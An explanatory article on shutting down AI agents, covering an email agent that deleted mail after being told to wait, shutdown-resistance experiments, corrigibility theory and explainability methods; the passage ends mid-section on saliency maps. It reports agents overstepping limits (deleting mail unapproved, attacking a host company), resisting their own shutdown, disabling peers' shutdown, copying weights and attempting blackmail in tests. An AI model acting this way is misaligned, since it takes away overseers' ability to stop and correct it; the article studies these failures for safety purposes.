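# Explainable AI, formal verification and fail-safes for AI agents that must stop when told

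## What it means to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as reading files, sending messages or running programs. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad text, but an agent's mistake keeps changing things until the agent finishes or somebody stops it. Anyone who runs an agent therefore needs a shutdown command (any instruction or signal to stop acting) that works. Engineers and researchers have proposed three kinds of remedy for agents that keep acting after being told to stop. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods for explaining to people why an AI system produced an output. Formal verification is machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the proof covers. A fail-safe is a design in which a fault or loss of control leaves the system in a safe state without the system's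 cooperation.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, set an agent called OpenClaw to work on her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own machines and connect to their mail, calendars and messaging apps. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini and sent it messages from her phone. She asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*). The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting emails without asking. It kept going after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended all the processes there by hand. This stopped the agent, but it had already trashed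 or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue attributed the failure to the size of her real inbox, which she said "triggered compaction", and compaction lost her instruction. A language model works only from the text that the surrounding software passes to it each time it runs. The context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the user's instructions share that space with every email the agent has opened. When the window is nearly full, the software compacts the session, typically by replacing the older text with a much shorter summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, where each round of compression loses some detail.

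Other software trims the history instead of summarising it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a testing tool that can clear the model's older reasoning first and then the results of its older actions. By default, it does this once the window is 90% full. Summarising is riskier for a rule like Yue's, because whatever writes the summary has to select what to keep. According to *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), an ordinary compactor cannot tell which sentences are safety rules, so it shrinks them at the same rate as the surrounding text. The summary can keep the task, "clean up the inbox", and lose "ask me first" without leaving an obvious gap.

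The incident is one person's account, backed by her screenshots, and PC Gamer (2026) allowed for the possibility that none of it was real. The mechanism, at least, holds up in an experiment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent tools to list, read and delete mail, and told it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. They let each session grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it, and sent a message such as "continue" that authorised nothing. Before compaction the agent deleted no mail in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the rule. The rule was in fact missing after compaction in 75 sessions, so in 47 the agent had lost its instruction and simply happened not to break it. (The 100 sessions combine 20 random starting points with five different continuation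 messages, which makes them fewer independent trials than they look.)

### Three routes for a shutdown command

Compaction may explain why the agent failed to ask, but not why the messages to stop had no effect, since those were recent. Explaining that requires distinguishing the model from the harness.

The model only takes in and produces text, so it can't delete an email itself. It can write a tool call, which is a structured request naming an action and its details, such as "delete these ten messages". The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input text, reads and carries out the tool calls, adds the results to the context and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model stops writing tool calls or the harness ends it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls the harness an "agentic framework" and describes it as the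 layer through which agents act in the world. The operating system and hardware beneath the harness can also end the loop by ending the program that runs it.

A shutdown command can enter at any of these levels, and what it depends on changes each time.

Yue sent her messages as text for the model to heed. Such a message joins the context, the model reads it the next time the harness runs the model, and whether anything stops depends on what the model writes next. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, as it stood in October 2026, a message sent during a run takes effect by default "at the next model boundary", so an action already under way would presumably finish first. Yue's posts, as quoted in the press, don't settle whether her messages arrived too late or arrived and made no difference. When Wang and colleagues restated the forgotten rule in the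 first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13. In those 13 sessions, the model deleted mail even though the rule was in its context.

The second route is a rule that the harness enforces. After Yue's post, other users told her that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, because OpenClaw's code has a fixed response to it. PC Gamer found "do not do that" and some variations on "stop" in her screenshots, but never the word on its own. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a change to the program, supports the commenters. It shows that the harness had until then compared each message with a list of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The typed command "/stop" also worked. If the whole message matched, the harness ended the run without passing the message to the model.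 A message with even one extra word went to the model as conversation.

The developers quickly lengthened the list. Their first revision added phrases such as "please stop" and "stop openclaw" and made the harness ignore trailing exclamation marks, but it included a test confirming that "do not do that" would still not count. According to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), test release 2026.2.24 added that phrase but still required the stop phrase to be the entire message, so "please stop deleting my mail" would still have gone to the model. The rule is presumably this strict because a looser one would abort the run whenever a user asked the agent to write to someone about a bus stop. But the user therefore has to know the words, and Yue, who works on AI safety, either didn't know them or didn't think of them as she watched her mail being deleted.

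A harness can also stop only what it tracks. The "/stop" command ends the current run, clears queued messages and stops any sub-agents the run has started. Programs that the agent has launched in the background need a separate command. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the user asks the agent to issue that command, which is the first route again.

Yue stopped the agent the third way, by cutting it off from outside. She ended its processes on the host machine, which did not depend on the model or on the harness's list of words. But she had to be close enough to run to the computer, and ending the processes restored none of the deleted mail. The method also worked because all the agent's processes were on that one machine. Outside cutoffs can be made at several layers, from withdrawing an agent's passwords to cutting the power. For some jobs an abrupt cut is itself harmful, because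 the safe state (the condition a system should end in when stopped) is not always "off".

### What the requirement is

Theorists had been trying to define good behaviour under a shutdown command for a decade before anyone's inbox was at stake. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. They set four minimum conditions:

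1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

Because this is a lot to ask, Soares and colleagues also studied a simpler version in which the only form of correction is a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goals. Soares and colleagues rule out an incentive to cause the press because an agent that values being shut down too highly could gain by behaving badly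 on purpose, so that its alarmed programmers press the button. An agent that values shutdown too little will give up some of what it is working for to keep the button from being pressed.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces this to three conditions. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, it doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and it otherwise pursues goals competently. Thornley calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to, and "useful" if it meets the last condition. He includes usefulness because a developer choosing between an agent that is only shutdownable and one that is only useful may well pick the useful one. He leaves out repairing broken buttons and ensuring that successor agents behave well, both of which Soares and colleagues count as part of corrigibility. Successor agents are already a practical concern, because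 an OpenClaw run can start sub-agents and "/stop" has to reach them too.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, proposes three changes to the three conditions. He replaces the button with a shutdown request in any form, and he ties the requirement to stated circumstances, since the right response to a request may differ between situations. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions are about to do great harm perhaps ought to encourage people to switch it off. The first two changes fit present-day agents better than a button does. Yue, for example, had only a chat window, a list of stop commands she wasn't using and a computer in another place. The third change is harder to judge, because it depends on trusting the agent to recognise when it is doing harm.

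Yue's agent failed the first of Thornley's conditions. Nothing in her account suggests that it broke the second, since it didn't touch the stop words or interfere with the processes she was ending. A more reliable stop mechanism can fix an agent that carries on because a command never took effect, but an agent that works to keep itself running may defeat that mechanism. Shutdown resistance is the usual name for behaviour by which an agent keeps itself running, or prevents a shutdown, after a command to stop. The term implies nothing about motive. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, some models resisted shutdown in the large majority of runs.

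Researchers disagree about where safety should come from. Soares and colleagues think it is unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a capable enough system might find a way around any restraint. They would instead remove the incentive to resist. Moon and Varshney think nobody can verify what a model has learned, so they prefer restraints that hold whatever the model does. The two approaches are compatible in practice, and a cautious developer would want both, but they lead to very different research.

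### Three remedies and how much each can promise

Explainable AI is meant to tell people what an agent is doing and why. Yue could see what her agent was doing, but its explanation of why was unreliable. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered her rule, its reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That fits poorly with her diagnosis that compaction had removed the rule. But her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have produced the same apology whether or not the rule was in its context when it started deleting. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what actually caused the output, whether or not people find it convincing, so the fluency of the agent's apology is not evidence that it was faithful.

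Formal verification is used to check whether an agent will halt in every case that its specification covers. The specification is the precise requirement that somebody wrote down. Suppose that in early February someone had proved that OpenClaw's harness always ends a run when a message matches its list. Even if the proof had been correct, Yue would still have lost her mail, because the specification was too narrow and the list didn't include "do not do that".

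A fail-safe stops the agent if it doesn't stop on command. Moon and Varshney's model is the nuclear reactor whose control rods drop under gravity when active control fails. A kill switch is a mechanism outside the model that ends an agent's operation. Ending the processes on the Mac mini was a kill switch, but it depended on Yue noticing the trouble and getting to the machine. A fail-safe harness would have refused any deletion without a recorded approval, so the mail would have stayed where it was even when the instruction was lost.

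These remedies also differ in how strong a claim they can support. Moon and Varshney rank guarantees in three levels by the range of situations each guarantee covers, and this ranking is useful well beyond their paper.

An empirical guarantee means that the safeguard held in the cases somebody tested. Yue had one because her agent had behaved well on a test inbox for weeks, but she hadn't tested it on a mailbox big enough to trigger compaction. Moon and Varshney include in this level deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave and monitoring of the text a model writes as it works towards an action.

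A distributional guarantee means that the safeguard holds at some rate over a stated range of inputs. If an agent stops in all of 100 independent trials drawn at random from that range, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Whether 3% is tolerable depends on what the agent can do while it keeps running. The estimate does not cover inputs outside the range, which may include the messages in a real inbox.

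A universal guarantee means that the safeguard holds in every case within stated assumptions. Moon and Varshney claim one for a small harness. Their proof allows the model to take any action, so it needs no assumptions about the model's behaviour. A universal claim can still be of little use, as the imaginary proof about OpenClaw's six words shows. The guarantee also depends heavily on its assumptions, and Moon and Varshney's main one is that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the interface they verified. The proof doesn't cover faults in the operating system or the hardware, or a background program that goes on acting without passing through the harness again.

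## Why agents ignore commands to stop, and how often tests find it

An agent may keep running after a shutdown command for at least four reasons, and a developer who misidentifies the reason will probably fix the wrong thing. The command may never reach the model, or the software may lose it. The command may conflict with the agent's task, and the model may misjudge which takes priority. Staying on may help the agent achieve its goal. Or training may have rewarded the model for getting past obstacles, so that it treats a shutdown as another obstacle. Tests have found shutdown resistance in many models, at rates from zero to almost 100%, but they are much better at measuring how often it happens than at identifying the cause.

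### Four causes and their remedies

Compaction seems to have removed Summer Yue's rule before her OpenClaw agent broke it, so this looks like a case of a lost command. Explaining the model's reasoning helps little here, because the model no longer has the text to reason about. The harness, which is ordinary software, should recognise the command and end the run itself, ideally with a proof that it always does so. The machine should also have a kill switch in case the harness fails.

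A conflict between instructions is harder to spot. Suppose a user tells an agent to finish ten maths problems, and the agent later gets a message that the machine is about to shut down. If nobody has said which matters more, a model that wrongly puts the task first will work around the shutdown to be helpful. The remedy is to state the priority in advance. Explainable AI helps because the model's written reasoning may show which instruction it put first.

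Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost anything. The standard example is self-preservation. Computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it's dead, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. If this is why an agent resists being stopped, clearer wording may reduce the resistance but won't remove its cause. Developers would have to remove the incentive to resist, which theorists have tried to do by changing what the agent prefers. In the meantime, developers would want a cutoff that the agent can't reach.

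Thorstad thinks this argument leaves out necessary premises. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but the agent can have several, and one may be to respect what people want. Anyone predicting shutdown resistance therefore has to say what else the agent values and how much. The argument needs even stronger premises in the cases that worry people most. If an agent's actions are about to wipe out humanity, the catastrophe would also set back many goals the agent might have, and shutdown would serve those goals better than carrying on. To predict resistance in such a case, the argument has to assume that the agent puts no value on human welfare, or values something else a good deal more. Thorstad is right that the hypothesis doesn't supply these premises. But nobody can yet list a model's goals and their weights either, so his objection doesn't settle whether agents will resist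 shutdown.

Some agents already gather resources that are useful for many goals without being told to. In 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents were given test tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might help the group. This is close to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and staying on, although these agents were seeking resources.

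The fourth cause is training. Developers teach models to carry out long tasks largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the program checks only the final answer, an attempt that gets round a missing permission scores as well as one that never met that obstacle, and better than one that stops to report it. Over many thousands of tasks, a model could learn to get round a shutdown notice in the same way. The remedy would be to penalise attempts that ignore a command to stop, and to include tasks in which stopping is the right answer. This explanation is plausible but largely untested. It also overlaps with the other causes, since a model trained this way is presumably more likely to put the task first when instructions conflict.

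### The Palisade tests

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test of shutdown resistance. Thorstad describes the 2026 paper on it, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, as the most comprehensive assessment so far. The researchers had thirteen leading models work through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

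The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this very surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The models differed much more once the researchers told them to comply. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers wrote that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". The behaviour of o3 and GPT-5 might be explained by the models misjudging which instruction took priority, but this explains Grok 4's 67% less well, because that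 instruction directly addressed the conflict between the shutdown and the task.

Where the instruction appears also seems to matter. According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of runs when the instruction was in the system prompt, compared with 92.6% when it had no such instruction. The system prompt is the text an operator sets before a conversation begins. It usually carries more authority than a user's message, so it is the natural place for a developer to put a shutdown rule.

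A small replication confirmed that models sometimes resist shutdown, but the exact rates remain uncertain. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a system prompt that told the model to allow the shutdown. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, while Palisade had reported 23.4% of 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals (8% to 22%, and 20.9% to 26.1%) barely overlap.

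### What Google DeepMind found in Gemini's reasoning

Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why agents ignore commands to stop, using a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro similar to Palisade's but with a stricter measure. Palisade counted a run as a failure only if the model succeeded in staying on. DeepMind's team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the request that triggered the shutdown, so a model that first tried to save its work failed even if it then shut down. By this measure, Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but in 84% when the user's message warned it in advance that a shutdown might come and that it must comply.

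The researchers then read what Gemini wrote immediately after the shutdown notice. Whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its main task, or at least avoid losing its unsubmitted answers. This suggested that the model had two instructions from the same user and no clear way to rank them. If so, telling it which instruction takes priority should end the resistance, whereas resistance caused by a strong drive to survive should continue.

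The team therefore rewrote the message to say that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions. In some earlier runs, Gemini had requested no problems because it reasoned that doing nothing was the way to accept a shutdown, so the new message also told it to keep requesting them. Gemini then stopped resisting, and did not resist in two further variations either. Each row below covers 1,000 runs.

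| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| Earlier instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Earlier instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace Gemini after a wipe | 100% |
| No clarification, but the shutdown request comes only after the task is complete | 100% |

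OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs in each of the last three settings. (Zero failures in 1,000 runs still allows a true failure rate of about 0.3%.)

The team added the warning about replacement to provoke resistance, since a model with a survival drive should resist most strongly when it faces deletion. Thorstad takes the same result as a sign that models comply when they know the reason for a shutdown, but the experiment can't support that, because those runs also contained the clarified instruction, which had already produced full compliance. It does show that the instruction still worked when models were warned they would be replaced.

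Gemini's reasoning also often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to classify the reasoning and checked a sample by hand. This idea appeared in 33% of the failures in the original setting, and in 89% of the smaller number that remained after the advance warning. One of the researchers compared the test to an escape room, where a player who is told that picking up the key will end the game may well assume that this is part of the game. A model that makes this assumption isn't a good subject for a study of self-preservation. Written reasoning can mislead, but the team didn't rely on it alone. They used it to predict the effect of changing the instructions, then changed them.

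Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. In the DeepMind team's test, Palisade's wording worked less well than the team's own. Compliance therefore depended on differences in phrasing that most users would never consider. The team concluded that the results suggested a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and gave little evidence that models were pursuing their own agenda. It didn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

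In a comment on the team's write-up, one critic objected that the new instruction left the underlying reasoning in place. In the critic's view, the model had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and an explicit order then outweighed that conclusion. The order would not prevent other unwanted behaviour that the same reasoning might lead to, and developers can't patch each case. The critic also expected the reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

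One of the researchers answered that a model which resists shutdown because of its current task differs from one that values its own survival in every situation. The researcher said the test was consistent with the first kind of model and gave no real evidence of the second, and argued that developers can avoid the worst long-term goals fairly easily if they can attach a plain-language constraint to any task and have the model put it first. The critic replied that an agent which rediscovers in each new session that staying on is useful would be about as dangerous as one with a permanent drive to stay on. The two sides largely agreed about what had happened in the test but disagreed about how far developers can control an agent's goals through instructions.

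The researchers called clearer instructions a stopgap. Another commenter asked whether a general statement would have been enough, such as telling the model that its real goal was to obey the user's intent. The reply was that it would not, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. This concession strengthens the critic's case, because a developer has to foresee the conflict to write the necessary instruction.

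A later Google DeepMind study supports the team's diagnosis, though. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the company's researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

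### Agents that protect other agents

Two studies from 2026 are harder to explain this way because the models interfered with other agents' shutdown, even without any emphasis on a goal.

Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses published the first in spring. They placed models in a fictional company and asked each one to assess another model's work, or to manage files on the server that held that model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers didn't tell the models to prevent the shutdown, only that the other model existed and how it had behaved towards them in the past.

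Kahn reports that all seven models in the original study interfered at significant rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had a good record with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Models also protected uncooperative peers, although less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown more often when it knew of a peer, in 31% of trials compared with 1% when it didn't. The conference version of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds Claude Opus 4.5 and reports the same pattern in all eight models.

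Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. The team lists several possibilities, including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models.

Independent researchers repeated the experiments on five of the models and found the same overall pattern, in which models protected friendlier peers more. Some rates differed widely, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The original team also got different figures for that model when it reran its unchanged test, possibly because Google had altered the model in the meantime. The independent researchers also tried replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, the rates of interference didn't differ significantly between the two versions. This makes special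 loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation, and an overly broad idea of harm fits the result better. They also compared three stages in the training of one small open model, but the total amount of interference barely changed, so they couldn't trace the behaviour to a particular stage.

The second study, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, came out on 23 September 2026. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested 17 models. According to Financial Express, agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Sabotage became more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. An explicit instruction not to interfere reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

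According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers asked the agents only to explore their environment, so that a shutdown wouldn't conflict with a task. When the agents did get an unrelated task, the sabotage almost stopped. It rose again if the task would trigger the shutdown, and it fell considerably when shutdown appeared as routine in the environment. Agents were also less likely to sabotage the shutdown of an agent they didn't know.

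These results complicate the explanation that agents resist shutdown because their instructions conflict. In Palisade's test the task seems to have caused the resistance, while here an unrelated task nearly removed it. An agent with nothing to do except look around may treat a shutdown mechanism as the most important thing it finds, and then act on it. If so, this behavior resembles Gemini's puzzle-solving, and 38.3% is a poor guide to how often an agent busy with work would interfere.

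Neither study shows that people can't switch off today's AI systems. The researchers built the scenarios, chose what the agents would learn about each other, and gave them the access they needed to interfere. Financial Express points out that the September study doesn't show an AI defeating a properly designed shutdown mechanism. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz team came closer to ordinary use by running part of its test in two harnesses that companies use, where Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the peer's weights. The most direct practical lesson is that organisations that let one agent supervise or shut down another shouldn't assume that the supervisor will do it. Hagendorff made a similar distinction earlier that month in Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher Hagendorff*, calling efforts to align AI with human goals "extremely successful" except in multi-agent systems that set their own goals.

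### Whether the results extend to catastrophes

Some researchers argue from these experiments that because current systems sometimes resist shutdown, future systems probably will too, and that some will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad expects little dispute that current systems sometimes resist shutdown or that future ones probably will, but he doesn't think the evidence supports the claim about catastrophes.

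He gives four reasons, all about Palisade's test. First, the models' task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe. Second, it was a single task in a single study. Third, most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks. The results from the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. Fourth, the DeepMind team removed the resistance in three models by clarifying the instructions further.

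In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies, where they could avoid replacement or protect their goals only through misconduct. LawAI, which studies law and AI, reports that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage and even murder. News Ghana reports that in one extreme scenario the models left an executive to die about 60% of the time on average. Most models still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic gave them no explicit goal. At least in simulation, then, the prospect of causing serious harm doesn't reliably make a model accept shutdown. With this experiment and the two multi-agent studies, the evidence now comes from several research groups and covers many kinds of task and models from most of the large developers.

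The simulations have the same weakness as the DeepMind team's puzzle, because a model may suspect that nobody is in danger. A better answer to Thorstad doesn't depend on them. His case against instrumental convergence relies on goals that a catastrophe would hinder. Such goals give an agent a reason to stop only if it realises that a catastrophe is coming, and people usually issue an emergency stop because they have noticed something the agent hasn't. An agent that misjudges the effects of its work could resist for the same reason as in the maths test, which is that the command would keep it from finishing its task.

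This answer doesn't give a probability of resistance in a catastrophe, and Thorstad is right that the test results don't either. He recommends that people make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them, especially where a catastrophe is possible. That is sensible advice for operators who can prepare their instructions in advance, but it helps less in an emergency, when someone like Yue is typing on a phone and may not have time to do either.

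## Explaining single decisions

When an agent keeps working after a stop command, its operator wants to know which part of the input led it to continue. It may be the command, the state of the task, or something nobody thought of. The oldest methods in explainable AI address such questions about one decision at a time. Many are feature attributions, which give each part of the input (a "feature") a number for its share in the decision. Researchers developed them for models that make a single prediction, such as whether a photo shows a wolf, but they apply just as well to a single choice between stopping and continuing.

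### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs no access to a model's internals, because it works by changing the input and watching the output. Suppose a harness used a small classifier to recognise stop commands, and the classifier missed "please stop deleting my mail". LIME would explain the miss in four steps:

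1. Make many copies of the message, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
3. Give more weight to the copies closest to the original message.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few words that reproduces the scores as well as possible.

The weights in the sum are the explanation. A large negative weight on "mail", for example, would suggest that the classifier had classified the message as an ordinary request about email. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how poorly g approximates the original model f near this input, π weights each copy by its closeness to the input, and Ω penalises complexity.

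LIME can reveal faults that accuracy scores don't. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. But if a model's behaviour is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no weighted sum will represent it faithfully. The random copies also add noise to the explanation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook this uncertainty.

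Shapley attribution borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout fairly among the players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payout. Start with every input at a baseline value, such as "no signal", switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. An input's effect may depend on which others are already on, so its Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order. For input i out of n:

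φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the inputs' credits and a base value add up to the output, missing inputs get no credit, and an input's credit never falls if the model changes to depend on it more. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three.

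This uniqueness holds only once someone has decided what "switched off" means. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes several definitions that researchers have used. The version above, which *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) calls baseline Shapley values, replaces missing inputs with values from one fixed reference input, while SHAP averages over typical values of the missing inputs. Exact computation is also slow because the number of sets doubles with each extra input. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets, so most tools sample instead.

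### Two agents with the same explanation

Suppose agent A halts if a stop signal is present or its task is finished, while agent B halts only if both are true.

| Stop signal | Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Unfinished | Continues | Continues |
| Present | Unfinished | Halts | Continues |
| Absent | Finished | Halts | Continues |
| Present | Finished | Halts | Halts |

Both agents halt in the last row, where the signal is on and the task is finished. Shapley values explain that halt by starting from a baseline of no signal and an unfinished task, changing the two inputs one at a time in both possible orders, and averaging each input's effect. Halting counts as 1 and continuing as 0. A halts after the first change, so the first input is credited with 1 and the second with 0. B halts only after the second change, so the credits are reversed. For both agents, the signal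 and the task are each credited with 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

The two explanations are identical, yet B ignores the signal whenever its task is unfinished, which is when an operator is most likely to send one. The arithmetic is correct. Shapley values divide up the change between the baseline and the actual situation, and the agents behave the same way in both. They differ only in the two middle rows, which the calculation averages together.

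If the baseline is instead a finished task with no signal, A has already halted, so its signal gets no credit, while B's signal gets all of it. A SHAP-style average that weights the four rows equally gives the signal a credit of one eighth for A and three eighths for B. In both cases, an operator who read the credit as a measure of obedience would choose B, the wrong agent.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, do better here. The usual example is telling a loan applicant what would have got the loan approved. For B, one counterfactual is "if the task had been unfinished, the agent would have continued", which exposes the fault. For A, no single change is enough, because either input alone keeps it halted. But B has a second counterfactual, "if there had been no signal, the agent would have continued", which sounds reassuring,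 and a tool that returns only one explanation might return that one.

In formal explainability, an abductive explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take, and removing any input from the set loses that guarantee. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) distinguishes this from a set with the fewest possible inputs, which is a stricter requirement. Abductive explanations show the difference between A and B that the operator needed to see, because the stop signal alone guarantees A's decision, while B's only abductive explanation contains both inputs.

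A simple procedure finds one abductive explanation. It fixes every input at its actual value, then frees them one at a time, fixing an input again if freeing it could change the decision. Freeing A's task first leaves the signal as the explanation, but freeing the signal first leaves only "task finished", which also suffices for A. An operator who cares about the signal should therefore check directly whether it suffices.

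The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, as *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out, whereas exact Shapley values require an average for every subset of inputs. But each check is hard to compute because it has to cover every value that the free inputs could take, which for a neural network is done with the solvers used in formal verification. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) acknowledges that computational complexity is a drawback of the formal approach. With a language model, letting a single paragraph of the prompt vary would mean considering every text that could replace it.

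Several papers from this line of research go further and argue that Shapley values are unfit for explanation. They call an input irrelevant if it appears in no abductive explanation, and look for cases where the Shapley ranking conflicts with this. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses examples small enough to enumerate exhaustively, while *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* adds initial results on publicly available classifiers. These conflicts show that the two notions of importance can disagree, though a defender could reply that Shapley values were never meant to measure sufficiency. A result in Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019) is harder to defend, because SHAP gave substantial credit to an input that a simple model didn't use.

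### Saliency maps

For images, attributions are usually saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that mattered. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The gradient can be close to zero where the output has already levelled off, even if the pixel was important in getting it there. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the actual image, and multiplying each pixel's total by the difference between its values in the two images.

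These maps can mislead because they look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that explains what a network has learned should change considerably in both tests.

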